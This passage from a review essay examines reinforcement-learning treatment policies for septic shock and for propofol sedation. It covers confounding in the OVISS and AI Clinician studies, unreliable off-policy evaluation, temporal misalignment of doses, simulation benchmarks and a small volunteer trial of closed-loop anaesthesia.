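The interval for the kidney result also needs an explanation. Matching the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar support (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). The number of patients who received this support was less than half the number who died. Fewer events normally give a wider interval, but this one is much narrower than the interval for death.

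### The case for the rule and its reception

Kalimouttou and colleagues give several reasons to think the benefit is real. Patients in septic shock often have too little of their own vasopressin. The drug may raise the filtering pressure in the kidneys, and it reduces the need for norepinephrine, which can disturb the heart's rhythm at high doses. A subgroup of an earlier randomised trial also suggested that vasopressin helps more in less severe shock. The association with lower mortality was consistent across three external datasets with different patients and clinical practices. The researchers acknowledge that early vasopressin may just be a sign of more attentive doctors, and they call for randomised trials before clinicians use the rule.

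Murray and colleagues consider the estimated benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest, citing pooled trials in which drugs of this type had a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). But a fall in mortality from 42% to 37% is a risk ratio of about 0.88, just inside that interval, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The trials also mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS is about when to start it.

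Lesnick, a clinician who summarised OVISS for the journal digest JournalFeed, called it interesting but not yet a reason to change practice. The Bottom Line supports a clinical evaluation in which a doctor checks each decision, preferably after an update with newer methods. Achamallah, an intensive care doctor interviewed by CHEST Physician, said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, but she thought it did show that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier. That conclusion would rest on the same comparison as a claim that reinforcement learning is better, so it is equally vulnerable to confounding.

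### Other studies of vasopressin timing

Other studies of hospital records reach different conclusions, partly because "early" can mean soon after shock begins or at a low dose of norepinephrine. Sacha and colleagues studied 1,409 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU, two of the databases used for OVISS. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) summarizes their work and reports that a higher norepinephrine dose or lactate level at the start of vasopressin predicted death. The time since shock began did not predict death once the analysis accounted for those two factors. In OVISS, time since onset was among the four variables that most influenced the rule's decisions.

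Readers have drawn conflicting conclusions from the Sacha study. Rimawi concludes that the severity of shock matters more than timing. ICU Management & Practice (2025) cites the same study, along with one by White and colleagues from 2024, as evidence that earlier vasopressin improves survival. That interpretation equates starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose with starting it early, but a low dose also means that the patient is less ill.

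A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Of 100 patients on norepinephrine at 0.1 µg/kg/min, 40 improve without needing more, and four of them die. The other 60 later need 0.4 µg/kg/min, and 30 of them die. Vasopressin has no effect on any of these outcomes. Mortality among patients who receive vasopressin is 34% if doctors give it to everyone at 0.1, but 50% if they wait until 0.4, because the 40 patients who improved never receive it and are not counted.

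Any study that compares only patients who received vasopressin faces this problem. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023) and *Vasopressin Initiation as a Second-Line VasoPressor in Early Septic Shock (VISPSS)* (Hailu, 2024) both divided such patients at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min. Statistical adjustment can make the two groups more alike, but the comparison still leaves out patients who recovered before reaching the higher dose. A trial can include them by assigning the threshold in advance, as in VASSPR (Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic), whose *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* describes a comparison between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min.

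*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) examined a hospital protocol for starting vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches 0.25 µg/kg/min and withholding it below that dose. More than half of the starts recommended by the OVISS rule would break this protocol. Yet in this small study of 155 patients, mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high without adherence (interval 1.08 to 4.85).

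A likely reason is that the patients whose care followed the protocol mostly had milder shock, much as in the example of a policy with no effect. Of these 98 patients, 63 received no vasopressin because their norepinephrine dose never reached the threshold. Of the 57 whose care did not follow the protocol, 38 reached the threshold but never received vasopressin. De Nadal names confounding by indication and time-dependent bias as possible explanations and draws no causal conclusion.

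## Rebuilding the models and moving them to other hospitals

If a policy reflects how patients respond to treatment, it should give similar advice when other researchers rebuild it from similar data, and it should work in hospitals outside its training data. A policy that fails these tests is hard to trust, but passing them does not rule out confounding, because a policy rebuilt from the same records can inherit the same bias. Researchers first rebuilt the AI Clinician within four months of its publication.

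### A patient with low blood pressure and no treatment

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, rebuilt the policy from its published description because they requested the code in October 2018 but didn't receive a link until February 2019. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and replaced the four-hour steps with one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20 for the clinicians on the scale from −100 to +100. The best rebuilt policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a mortality of about 30%.

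The researchers then plotted one patient's blood pressure next to the doses the clinicians gave and the doses the policy recommended. Between hours 20 and 35, the mean pressure was below 65 mm Hg much of the time, yet the policy recommended no treatment. Jeter and colleagues concluded that the policy, despite its high estimated value, had not learned the connection between low blood pressure and the need for fluids and vasopressors.

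Komorowski and colleagues replied in March 2019 that this showed nothing about the AI Clinician, since the patients, the time steps and the model were all different. They argued that Jeter and colleagues had also removed one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all, by including only patients who had received both treatments. They called the patient "cherry-picked" and pointed out that the clinicians had behaved strangely too. The clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, probably for a reason that isn't in the records.

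These are fair objections to drawing conclusions from one patient. But the reply does not show what the AI Clinician would have recommended for this patient, although the patient came from the database its developers used for training. Jeter and colleagues also had a good reason to look at individual patients, because a policy can have a high average value even if it undertreats a small group who urgently need treatment.

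### Why no treatment scored well

The original AI Clinician paper compared its policy with one that never gives any drug. In most of the 500 models, this zero-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Jeter and colleagues took that as a sign that the model or the evaluation was flawed.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug estimate was meaningless, since it described only untreated patients, who were the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician's own estimate had the same problem. If that estimate favoured healthy, untreated patients, they argued, the policy would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them.

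This argument is inconclusive, because the bias depends on which patients keep their weight in the estimate. Even if a policy recommends vasopressors to many patients, its estimated value can come mainly from mildly ill patients for whom both the policy and the doctor chose no drug. The AI Clinician's implausibly high estimated value suggests that something like this happened. Comparing how ill the heavily weighted patients were with how ill the rest were would have tested this directly.

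The AI Clinician's doses were calculated from a table of transitions, without importance sampling weights. Jeter and colleagues were therefore partly wrong in a related claim, that importance sampling teaches the policy to avoid treating very sick patients so that their deaths do not count against it. The weights did influence which of the 500 policies the researchers kept, though, which could produce a similar result.

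Suppose that 80 mildly ill patients each have a 10% risk of death and 20 severely ill patients each have a 50% risk. A policy that agrees with the doctors about every patient has an estimated value of 64. A second policy agrees only about the mild cases and recommends doses for the severe ones that no doctor gave. The severe cases then have zero weight, and the second policy's estimated value is 80. Researchers who keep the highest-scoring policy would choose the second one, although nobody knows how it would affect the sickest patients.

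### Blood pressure, survival and unusual advice

The two groups also disagreed about what the policy should aim for. Jeter and colleagues objected that a reward based only on survival gives the algorithm no reason to correct low blood pressure. They also worried that it might recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure, which they considered harmful.

Komorowski and colleagues answered that nobody knows the best blood pressure for each patient, and repeated their argument that early vasopressors can reduce the amount of fluid patients receive. They also cited a trial in which earlier norepinephrine improved control of shock.

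Their reply also defends the policy in two ways that are in tension. On safety, they stress that the AI Clinician chooses only among doses that clinicians gave relatively often. But when Jeter and colleagues object that two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and so did not need the system, Komorowski and colleagues answer that AI may point to treatment patterns that are "new or infrequent". Both statements can be true if the policy recommends a familiar dose for patients who rarely received it, but the records contain the least evidence for those patients.

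The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about how to explain the policy. Komorowski and colleagues had trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether a patient would receive a drug. They then ranked the variables by their importance to the predictions. Jeter and colleagues objected that such a ranking does not explain why the policy recommended a particular dose for a particular patient, and Komorowski and colleagues accepted this. Jeter and colleagues also mistakenly expected the rankings for doctors and for the policy to be nearly identical. As Komorowski and colleagues pointed out in their reply, the two models predict different decisions.

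Komorowski and colleagues repeated that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses to patients directly, and that it needed testing in real time. Jeter and colleagues had objected partly to how the press had repeated the paper's claims, which a careful technical reply could do little to change.

### The same policy in other hospitals

The AI Clinician's main protection against overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of one dataset, was its test on the much larger eRI database. Jeter and colleagues questioned whether this was a valid test. They pointed out that Philips Healthcare, which employed one of the AI Clinician's developers, had supplied the data, and that only 2.3% of the original records remained in the final analysis. They also calculated that 83.5% of the patients had sepsis, which they called absurd.

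The 83.5% rate comes from a wrong denominator. Jeter and colleagues divided the number of patients with sepsis by the size of a group that excluded about 901,000 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no samples tested for infection. When Komorowski and colleagues included these patients, the rate was 10.4% (107,450 out of 1,030,013).

Missing records are a more serious problem. Many hospitals had sent vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions to the database, but not the running rates of their infusion pumps. Without those rates, researchers cannot tell how much vasopressor a patient received. The database also contained more than 10,000 free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Komorowski and colleagues excluded hospitals with unreliable records using preset rules. They argued that how patients respond to fluid should have little to do with whether a hospital's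 IT department had connected its pumps.

That is probably true of the response to fluid, but a hospital with well-connected pumps may also have more staff or treat different patients. The test results therefore apply more to hospitals with good records than to hospitals in general. The time window also differed. In MIMIC-III, it was based on when each patient's sepsis began. The eRI was too large for this, so the researchers used the first 72 hours in intensive care for patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission.

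Jeter and colleagues also compared the mortality curves from the two databases. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the policy recommended. In the eRI, receiving as much as 1.2 litres less seemed to make no difference to mortality. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the MIMIC-III curve was noisier because it came from 3,417 patients, compared with about 80,000 in the eRI. They also said that doctors do not know whether giving less fluid is harmful, and cited a small trial whose results tended to favour restricting fluid.

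If giving less fluid than the policy recommends does no harm, however, the eRI result does not support the policy's advice to give those patients more. The original curves cannot resolve this question, because random doses can produce similar curves. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also plotted the total absolute differences, so that excesses and shortfalls no longer cancelled out.

### Changing one design choice at a time

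Jeter and colleagues changed the patients and the time step together, so nobody could tell which change mattered. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues varied the design choices one at a time. They trained deep Q-networks on 7,956 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

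Their baseline model used one-hour steps and an LSTM, a network that compresses the patient's history into a set of numbers. The state included the total amount of each treatment given so far. A separate model predicted the patient's risk of dying within 30 days, and the reward at each step was the fall in the log-odds of death. If the predicted risk fell from 50% to 40%, the odds fell from 1 to 0.67 and the reward was about 0.41.

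Off-policy estimates are unreliable, so Lu and colleagues compared the policies' recommendations. They counted how often each policy chose each of the 25 combinations across all test patients. For most settings, they trained the model five times and kept the version with the highest estimated value.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave out earlier treatment | Vasopressor at every step; average vasopressor dosing 1.6–1.8 times as high, fluid 1.7–3.1 times |
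| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors recommended 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
| Use a GRU network in place of the LSTM | Fluid recommended much more often |
| Change only the random seed | Similar estimated value, but different vasopressor doses |

A model that leaves out earlier treatment can misjudge the effect of the next dose. In a hypothetical example, 200 patients have the same blood pressure and laboratory results. Half have had two litres of fluid and have an 80% chance of survival. The other half have had eight litres, which has damaged their lungs, and have a 50% chance. One more litre makes no difference to either group, but doctors give it to 80 of the first group and only 20 of the second. Among the 100 patients who receive the extra litre, 64 + 10 = 74 survive,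 compared with 16 + 40 = 56 of the 100 who do not. A model that lacks data on the earlier fluid will estimate that another litre raises survival by 18 percentage points.

The model repeats this mistake because its state does not include the running total of fluid given. It recommends a litre at every step and never reaches a point where it would stop. Lu and colleagues noted that all three earlier deep Q-learning studies of sepsis had left treatment history out of the state.

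The other results are harder to explain. LSTM and GRU networks do much the same job and perform about equally well on many tasks, so a doctor has no reason to prefer one. Yet the choice between them changed how much fluid the policy recommended and how other choices affected it. Four-hour steps led to more high doses of vasopressor with the LSTM, but more high doses of fluid with the GRU.

Even the random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers before training and has no medical meaning, affected the recommendations. Policies trained with different seeds had similar estimated values but recommended vasopressors in quite different patterns, and they varied even more with long-term rewards. Researchers who report a policy from only one seed are therefore reporting one of several that their own evaluation cannot distinguish.

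When Lu and colleagues also compared patients by severity, the learned policies showed the reverse of the pattern a doctor would want. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as physicians to recommend vasopressors. In the sickest patients, physicians commonly gave the maximum doses of both vasopressors and fluids, while the policies rarely recommended them.

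*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found a similar bias against aggressive treatment and attributed it to confounding, since patients who receive more treatment die more often. The paper proposed a correction and a system that shows doctors several acceptable options and its confidence in each. Confounding explains the low doses for the sickest patients well, but it would not make a policy give extra vasopressors to mildly ill patients. A likelier cause of those extra doses is that few mildly ill patients received the drugs.

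Lu and colleagues' study used fewer than half as many patients as the AI Clinician, and policies trained on less data tend to vary more. It counted recommendations across all patients, so it could miss differences between policies that give the same doses to different people. The researchers stress that nothing in the records shows which version is best. A large effect may mean that a choice is important to get right, as with treatment history, or that the method is unstable.

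They suggest looking for advice that stays the same under many reasonable designs and having doctors and epidemiologists examine it separately. More frequent use of vasopressors is the obvious candidate. The AI Clinician and Lu and colleagues' baseline both recommended it. In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 10.7% of patients received a vasopressor in the first two hours after onset, and 14.1% would have under the model's recommendations. However, one of the 2017 policies with continuous states used vasopressors sparingly. Most of these models also learned from the same Boston hospital's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent studies would be.

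### Random doses that outscored doctors

Lu and colleagues changed the policies, while Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concentrated on how researchers score them. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the MIMIC-III sepsis data, using different combinations of algorithms, rewards, patient groups and estimation methods. They kept the four-hour steps and 25 actions but predicted death in hospital, and they removed patients with gaps in their records.

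They included comparisons that many earlier studies had left out. One was a network that only imitates doctors. Others were naive rules that no one would use on a patient, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the largest ones. If a naive rule scores better than the doctors, the scoring method is probably wrong.

The following results cover all the test patients and use a reward based on NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated mainly from vital signs. The reward ranges from −1 to 0 at each step, so a total closer to zero is better. The doctors' actual result was −4.39.

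| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the largest doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Always the smallest doses | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Network imitating doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the doctors, the network imitating them and conservative Q-learning. Deep Q-learning scored slightly higher than random doses, and another naive rule scored slightly higher than both. A paper that compared only deep Q-learning with the doctors could have reported a clear improvement of 0.60, but random doses scored 0.55 higher than the doctors without any learning.

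The doubly robust estimates are even stranger, because every policy beats the doctors by a wide margin, including the one that always gives the largest doses. A total of −0.19 would mean nearly normal vital signs throughout the stay, which is hardly possible in patients who are already ill when they arrive. The network imitating doctors should score about the same as the doctors, but its estimate is about four points better. Since the estimate is so far off for the policy whose result is easiest to check, the other estimates in the column are worthless as evidence of benefit.

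Batch-constrained Q-learning and the smallest-dose rule have almost identical scores. The scores alone don't show whether this is because the algorithm's advice was close to always giving the smallest doses or because the same few patients dominated both estimates.

The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the reward. Deep Q-learning won most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning with a reward for survival alone. With a reward based on SOFA, imitation won more often than any of the reinforcement learning methods. A policy could also score well while differing from medical practice. Deep Q-learning's agreement with doctors was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.30 for the imitating network.

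Luo and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the estimated clinician policy. The model was least accurate for the smallest probabilities, which produce the largest weights. The researchers tried calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, but it made the largest weights even larger, and some naive rules still beat the doctors.

This paper shows that the usual estimates cannot reliably tell these policies apart, not that random treatment is as good as reinforcement learning or that doctors do worse than chance. Luo and colleagues still see a sign that reinforcement learning could improve the treatment of particular groups. In patients who were quickly getting out of danger but had unstable scores, conservative Q-learning beat the imitating network on nearly every measure (−1.90 compared with −3.01 by weighted importance sampling). But this was one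 of 12 groups, and with several algorithms and measures, some favourable results would be likely by chance. The estimates in that group also come from the same methods that favoured random doses elsewhere.

### Doses paired with the wrong measurements

Jeter and colleagues had warned that four-hour averages can make it look as if doctors gave vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Seven years later, *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) examined how such "temporal misalignment" affects sepsis policies. Shengpu Tang of Emory University, who led the study, also worked on the comparison of time steps.

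The problem is easiest to see on a timeline. In this hypothetical case, the patient's pressure is 72 mm Hg through the morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | Pressure begins to fall |
| 13:00 | Pressure reaches 52 |
| 13:30 | Nurse starts norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min |
| 13:45 | Pressure is back at about 75 and stays there |
| 16:00 | The four-hour step ends, with an average pressure of about 70 |

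A model that takes the state and the dose from the same time step pairs the norepinephrine with an average blood pressure of 70, even though that average includes more than two hours of readings taken after the drug was started.

The harm goes beyond giving unnecessary drugs to patients with normal pressure, because patients who respond to the drug end up in different states from those who don't. Suppose 100 patients with a pressure of 52 receive norepinephrine. It works quickly in 70, of whom 7 die, and fails in 30, of whom 18 die. Another 100 patients with the same pressure receive no drug, and 40 of them die. Mortality is 25% with the drug and 40% without it, so these patients should be treated.

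In the misaligned data, the 70 patients who responded have a normal average pressure, so they are no longer counted in the low-pressure state. Only the 30 who did not respond remain in it, and 60% of them die, compared with 40% of untreated patients. The algorithm then learns to withhold norepinephrine from patients with low blood pressure. This could produce the kind of inaction that Jeter and colleagues saw in their rebuilt policy, although fewer patients would recover within their one-hour steps.

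Sun and Tang's fix was to pair each state with the next step's dose. In this timeline, that would pair the norepinephrine with the morning's blood pressure of 72 and leave out the collapse that made the nurse act.

Lu and colleagues used a more precise method in 2020. When a treatment began in the middle of a step, they ended the step at that moment and moved any later measurements to the next one. In the timeline, the hour before the dose would run from 12:30 to 13:30 and include the fall in pressure. They described this as rare in reinforcement learning but necessary, since a model should not adjust for measurements taken after treatment. Their comparison of one-hour and four-hour steps does not isolate the harm from misalignment, because longer steps also blur rapid changes and leave the policy fewer chances to act.

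Fixed time steps cause problems even when the order of events is right. Doctors act when a patient changes, and the time between their decisions varies. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained policies on data resampled to regular intervals, then tested them in a simple grid game and on simulated patients with diabetes. The policies did worse when they had to act at natural intervals. Off-policy estimates made from similarly processed data did not show this drop, and the researchers warn that such estimates could lead to clinical trials starting too early.

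That experiment did not involve sepsis, where the loss could be larger or smaller. But it shows a failure that testing on another hospital's records would not reveal. The second test repeats the first test's mistake if researchers divide both hospitals' data into the same four-hour steps and pair doses with states in the same way.

### Artificial patients with known outcomes

Frost and colleagues could detect the drop only because they controlled the simulation. In a simulation, researchers can run the policy on thousands of artificial patients, count the deaths and compare the result with the off-policy estimate. Lu and colleagues had called for realistic simulations so that researchers could check which design choices lead to good policies.

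Several groups have since built shared benchmarks, which let different teams test their algorithms on the same artificial patients. ICU-Sepsis is a decision process built from real medical data, and EpiCare covers sequences of treatment more generally. A newer benchmark, MedGym, varies the test conditions. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by MedGym's developers, compares fixed with flexible treatment times, different degrees of tailoring to the patient, and learning from stored data with learning by trial. It measures both safety over the whole course of treatment and the final benefit. These choices materially changed the conclusions about which policies were good. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' results, but here the researchers could observe the outcomes directly.

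A benchmark can reveal that an algorithm fails even under simple, known conditions, or that an estimator gives the wrong value. But a policy's success on a benchmark does not show that it would help real patients, especially if the designers derived the artificial patients' responses from hospital records. In the earlier example of 200 patients whose records did not show how ill they looked, a simulator built from those records would give every untreated patient an 86% chance of survival. An algorithm that learned never to use the drug would achieve 86% survival in the simulator, and an off-policy estimate would correctly predict that figure, but the true survival rate for the real patients would still be 70%.

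## Sedation dosing in simulated patients, volunteers and hospital records

Simulations of patients with sepsis are usually built from hospital records. Sedation researchers have better data, because pharmacologists have given volunteers measured doses of propofol and recorded how it spreads through the body and acts on the brain. A program can learn by trial and error in a simulation built on these experiments, without confounding by indication, because no doctor chose the doses. One group then let a policy trained this way control propofol doses in people.

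### How a simulated patient responds to propofol

A simulated patient combines a pharmacokinetic model, which calculates where the drug goes, with a pharmacodynamic model, which calculates its effect. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Closed-Loop Anesthesia Control* (Borera, Moore and Pyeatt, 2012) reports that the Schnider model, a widely used pharmacokinetic model, is based on 24 volunteers aged 25 to 81. It divides the body into three compartments. The pump delivers propofol into a central compartment, roughly the blood. The drug moves back and forth between this compartment and two groups of tissues, one that absorbs it quickly and one that absorbs it slowly, and only metabolism removes it permanently.

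The brain responds late, so the model adds a small fourth compartment called the effect site. If *C* is the concentration in the blood and *C*ₑ the concentration at the effect site, then

change in *C*ₑ per minute = *k* × (*C* − *C*ₑ)

With a typical *k* of 0.17, the effect site closes half of the gap in about four minutes. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment on 18 volunteers in which *k* ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. Closing half of the gap takes almost nine minutes at the lowest value and less than three at the highest.

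A response curve then converts the effect-site concentration into a bispectral index (BIS), the brain-wave score that runs from 100 (awake) to 0:

BIS = 100 × [ 1 − *C*ₑ^γ / (*C*ₑ^γ + *C*₅₀^γ) ]

*C*₅₀ is the concentration that halves the index, and γ (not the discount factor here) sets how steep the curve is. With a γ of 3 and an effect-site concentration of 3.25 micrograms per millilitre, the index is 65 in a patient with a *C*₅₀ of 4, 44 in a more sensitive patient with a *C*₅₀ of 3, and 78 in a more tolerant one with a *C*₅₀ of 5. A fixed dose for the average patient would leave some patients much too deeply sedated and others nearly awake.

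### Learning to hold a target

Closed-loop control corrects for these differences by measuring the index and adjusting the pump. Moore and colleagues trained a policy that does this every five seconds. Its state describes how far the index is from the target and whether the gap is growing. The action is one of 15 infusion rates, from zero to 60 mg of propofol per minute, and the reward is the negative of the gap's size.

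Training used 50 million simulated sessions of 83 minutes each, which took about a week on a desktop computer and would take nearly 8,000 years with a real patient. The policy had to learn that it can deepen sedation quickly but can lighten it only by stopping the pump and waiting.

The discount factor was 0.69 per step, so an error 30 seconds in the future counted only 11% as much as an immediate one. Yet a dose of propofol takes more than two minutes to reach its full effect. This short horizon may have contributed to the oscillation that the researchers later saw in some volunteers.

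Noise in the index makes control harder. The simulation used random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about 10% of unsmoothed readings would be more than 5 points off target even if the patient were held exactly at it. Smoothing the readings reduces the noise but adds delay. In Moore and colleagues' pilot tests on volunteers, the delays from the smoothing filter and the drug together made the index swing above and below the target. They fixed this by grading each difference between the reading and the target as partly negative, partly near zero or partly positive, so that small fluctuations had less influence on the dose.

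*An Adaptive Neural Network Filter for Improved Patient State Estimation* (Borera, Moore and colleagues, 2011) addresses the same problem with a neural network that estimates the patient's state from the noisy signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) describes this filter as a way to improve reinforcement learning control of propofol. Borera, Moore and Pyeatt dropped the filter in their 2012 paper. Their policy keeps a range of possible values for the patient's compartment volumes and clearance rates, and narrows it as BIS readings arrive. It chooses among 43 infusion rates by simulating the effect of each.

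### Sedation and blood pressure together

Propofol also lowers blood pressure. In *Closed-loop control of anesthesia and mean arterial pressure using reinforcement learning* (Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad, 2015), the policy aims for a BIS of 65 and a mean arterial pressure of 80 mm Hg, using propofol alone. To keep the table small, the researchers combined the two percentage errors into one number:

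*e* = √(8 × BIS error² + pressure error²)

The state depends on *e* and on whether the BIS is above or below its target, which gives 20 states. The policy chooses one of 20 infusion rates every six seconds. The reward is the fraction by which *e* shrinks, or zero if it does not shrink.

In two-hour tests on 30 simulated patients, the BIS stayed within 5 points of the target 90.4% of the time, with a median absolute error of 4.2%. Blood pressure was harder to control. It stayed within 5 mm Hg of the target 76.7% of the time, and that figure covers only 60% of the patients. The tests did not include a conventional controller on the same patients, so they show that the policy can hold a target, but not that it does so better than simpler methods.

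The combined error is also dangerous because squaring the pressure error discards its sign. Suppose the BIS is 68, which means sedation is slightly too light. At a pressure of 80, *e* is 13. At 70 or 90, *e* is 18, which puts the patient in the next state up. The policy therefore gives the same dose whether the pressure is too low or too high, although propofol would help with a high pressure and worsen a low one.

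Padmanabhan and colleagues saw this effect when they disturbed the blood pressure of one simulated patient. The average BIS fell from 68.2 to 66.8 when they raised the pressure by 10 mm Hg, and to 66.9 when they lowered it by 10. They note that the patient was slightly more sedated in both cases but consider this acceptable because the BIS stayed within 5 points of the target. But a clinician would not want a drop in blood pressure to lead to deeper sedation.

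### Continuous doses against a conventional controller

The usual comparator in this field is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which has been standard in industry for decades. It sets the dose by adding three terms, based on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Moore, Quasny and Doufas (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning Versus Proportional-Integral-Derivative Control of Hypnosis in a Simulated Intraoperative Patient*, write that such controllers already outperform manual control. If a learned policy holds a BIS target better than a clinician, the advantage may therefore come from automation rather than reinforcement learning.

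In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020) replaced the table with a small neural network. Its inputs are the current error, the change over the past 30 seconds, the target, and a forecast of how the effect-site concentration will change over the next 30 seconds. The forecast comes from a drug model of an average patient.

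The researchers trained the network with the cross-entropy method. The program treats the same simulated patient 16 times with partly random doses, keeps the best 30% of the attempts, and adjusts the network to make the doses in those attempts more likely. It then moves on to another patient. During training, the network could only give a fixed dose or nothing in each five-second step. In testing, it performed best when the researchers used its probability of giving the dose to set the infusion rate, so a probability of 40% became 40% of the maximum rate.

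| Result in 1,000 simulated patients | Learned policy | PID controller |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Time at least 5% away from the target | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| Average propofol per session | 2,430 mg | 2,457 mg |

The learned policy's error was half as large, but the test setup favoured it. The policy trained on patients drawn from the same range as the test patients, with a *C*₅₀ between 2 and 6. The researchers tuned the PID controller on a single patient with a *C*₅₀ of 2.5, who was more sensitive than most of the test patients. The PID controller also had no drug model to forecast the effect of doses already given. Schamberg and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to the policy's richer information and accept that better tuning might have helped the PID controller. The difference is also small in absolute terms, since 1.7% of a target of 50 on a 100-point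 scale is less than one point.

The same group later trained a policy that could choose any infusion rate from the start. Its median error was 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for a PID controller. When they ran it on recordings of nine operations, it recommended doses consistent with those the anaesthesiologists had given. In an MIT News article, the researchers acknowledge that the policy is not optimised for inducing anaesthesia and depends on accurate data about patients' level of unconsciousness.

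Newer studies have also used simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists a 2025 study by Zhang and Wang, whose policy kept the BIS between 40 and 60 for longer than a PID controller did and used less propofol. Li and colleagues (2025) trained several cooperating policies to give propofol with the painkiller remifentanil, and reported steadier doses and circulation.

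A weakness of all these simulations is that the test patients obey the same kind of equations as the training patients. Varying the numbers in the equations shows whether a policy can handle unusual sensitivity to the drug, but researchers need data from real people to learn what happens when the equations themselves are wrong.

### Fifteen volunteers

Moore and colleagues tested their policy on 15 healthy volunteers, 11 men and 4 women aged 18 to 26, in an operating room at Stanford. An anaesthesiologist started the system with a BIS target of 40 or 60. After 15 minutes at the target, the team applied a painful electrical stimulus to the volunteer's thigh to imitate surgery, then let the system run for another 15 minutes. They repeated the procedure at the other target, giving about an hour of steady control per person.

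The team took several precautions:

- They first tested the policy for four simulated hours on each of 1,000 varied patients, and the lead clinician reviewed the results before approving the human study.
- They fixed the policy before the study, so it did not learn or experiment while treating anyone.
- Volunteers fasted for at least six hours, and staff monitored their vital signs to the standards used for surgery.
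- A clinical team stayed with the volunteers and could step in.

The last precaution was essential, because the system could not reliably handle a long interruption of the BIS signal.

The goal was to keep the BIS within 5 points of the target at least 80% of the time. The policy met this goal according to one of the paper's tables but not according to another. The middle column below gives the medians of the figures reported for each volunteer, and the last column gives the medians printed in the paper's summary.

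| Target | Median of individual results | Median in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 67.2% | 79.0% |
| Both together | 76.1% | 85.5% |

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Only four of the 15 volunteers reached 80% over the whole session, according to the individual figures. The lowest result at a single target, 27.7%, came from a volunteer who coughed heavily and later admitted to having a cold. Control at 40 was probably worse because the response curve flattens at high concentrations, so the same change in dose has less effect. The body also holds more propofol at that depth, and its tissues keep releasing the drug after the pump stops.

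The simulation overestimated the policy's accuracy. The median absolute error was 3.3% in simulated patients but 6.4% in the volunteers. The drug model often predicted a volunteer's BIS far too high or too low, but the policy still brought most volunteers close to the target because it reacted to the measured BIS instead of relying on the prediction. This is good evidence that a policy learned in simulation can adapt to real people.

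The study had no control group, so it is not evidence that the policy is better than an anaesthesiologist. Moore and colleagues compared their results with published figures for other controllers, but some of those figures came from patients having surgery, who are harder to keep stable than resting volunteers. The policy also took about 12.5 minutes to put people under, because its reward discouraged overshooting the target. Anaesthesiologists normally give a large first dose and correct any overshoot afterwards, and Moore and colleagues concede that few surgeons would like the wait.

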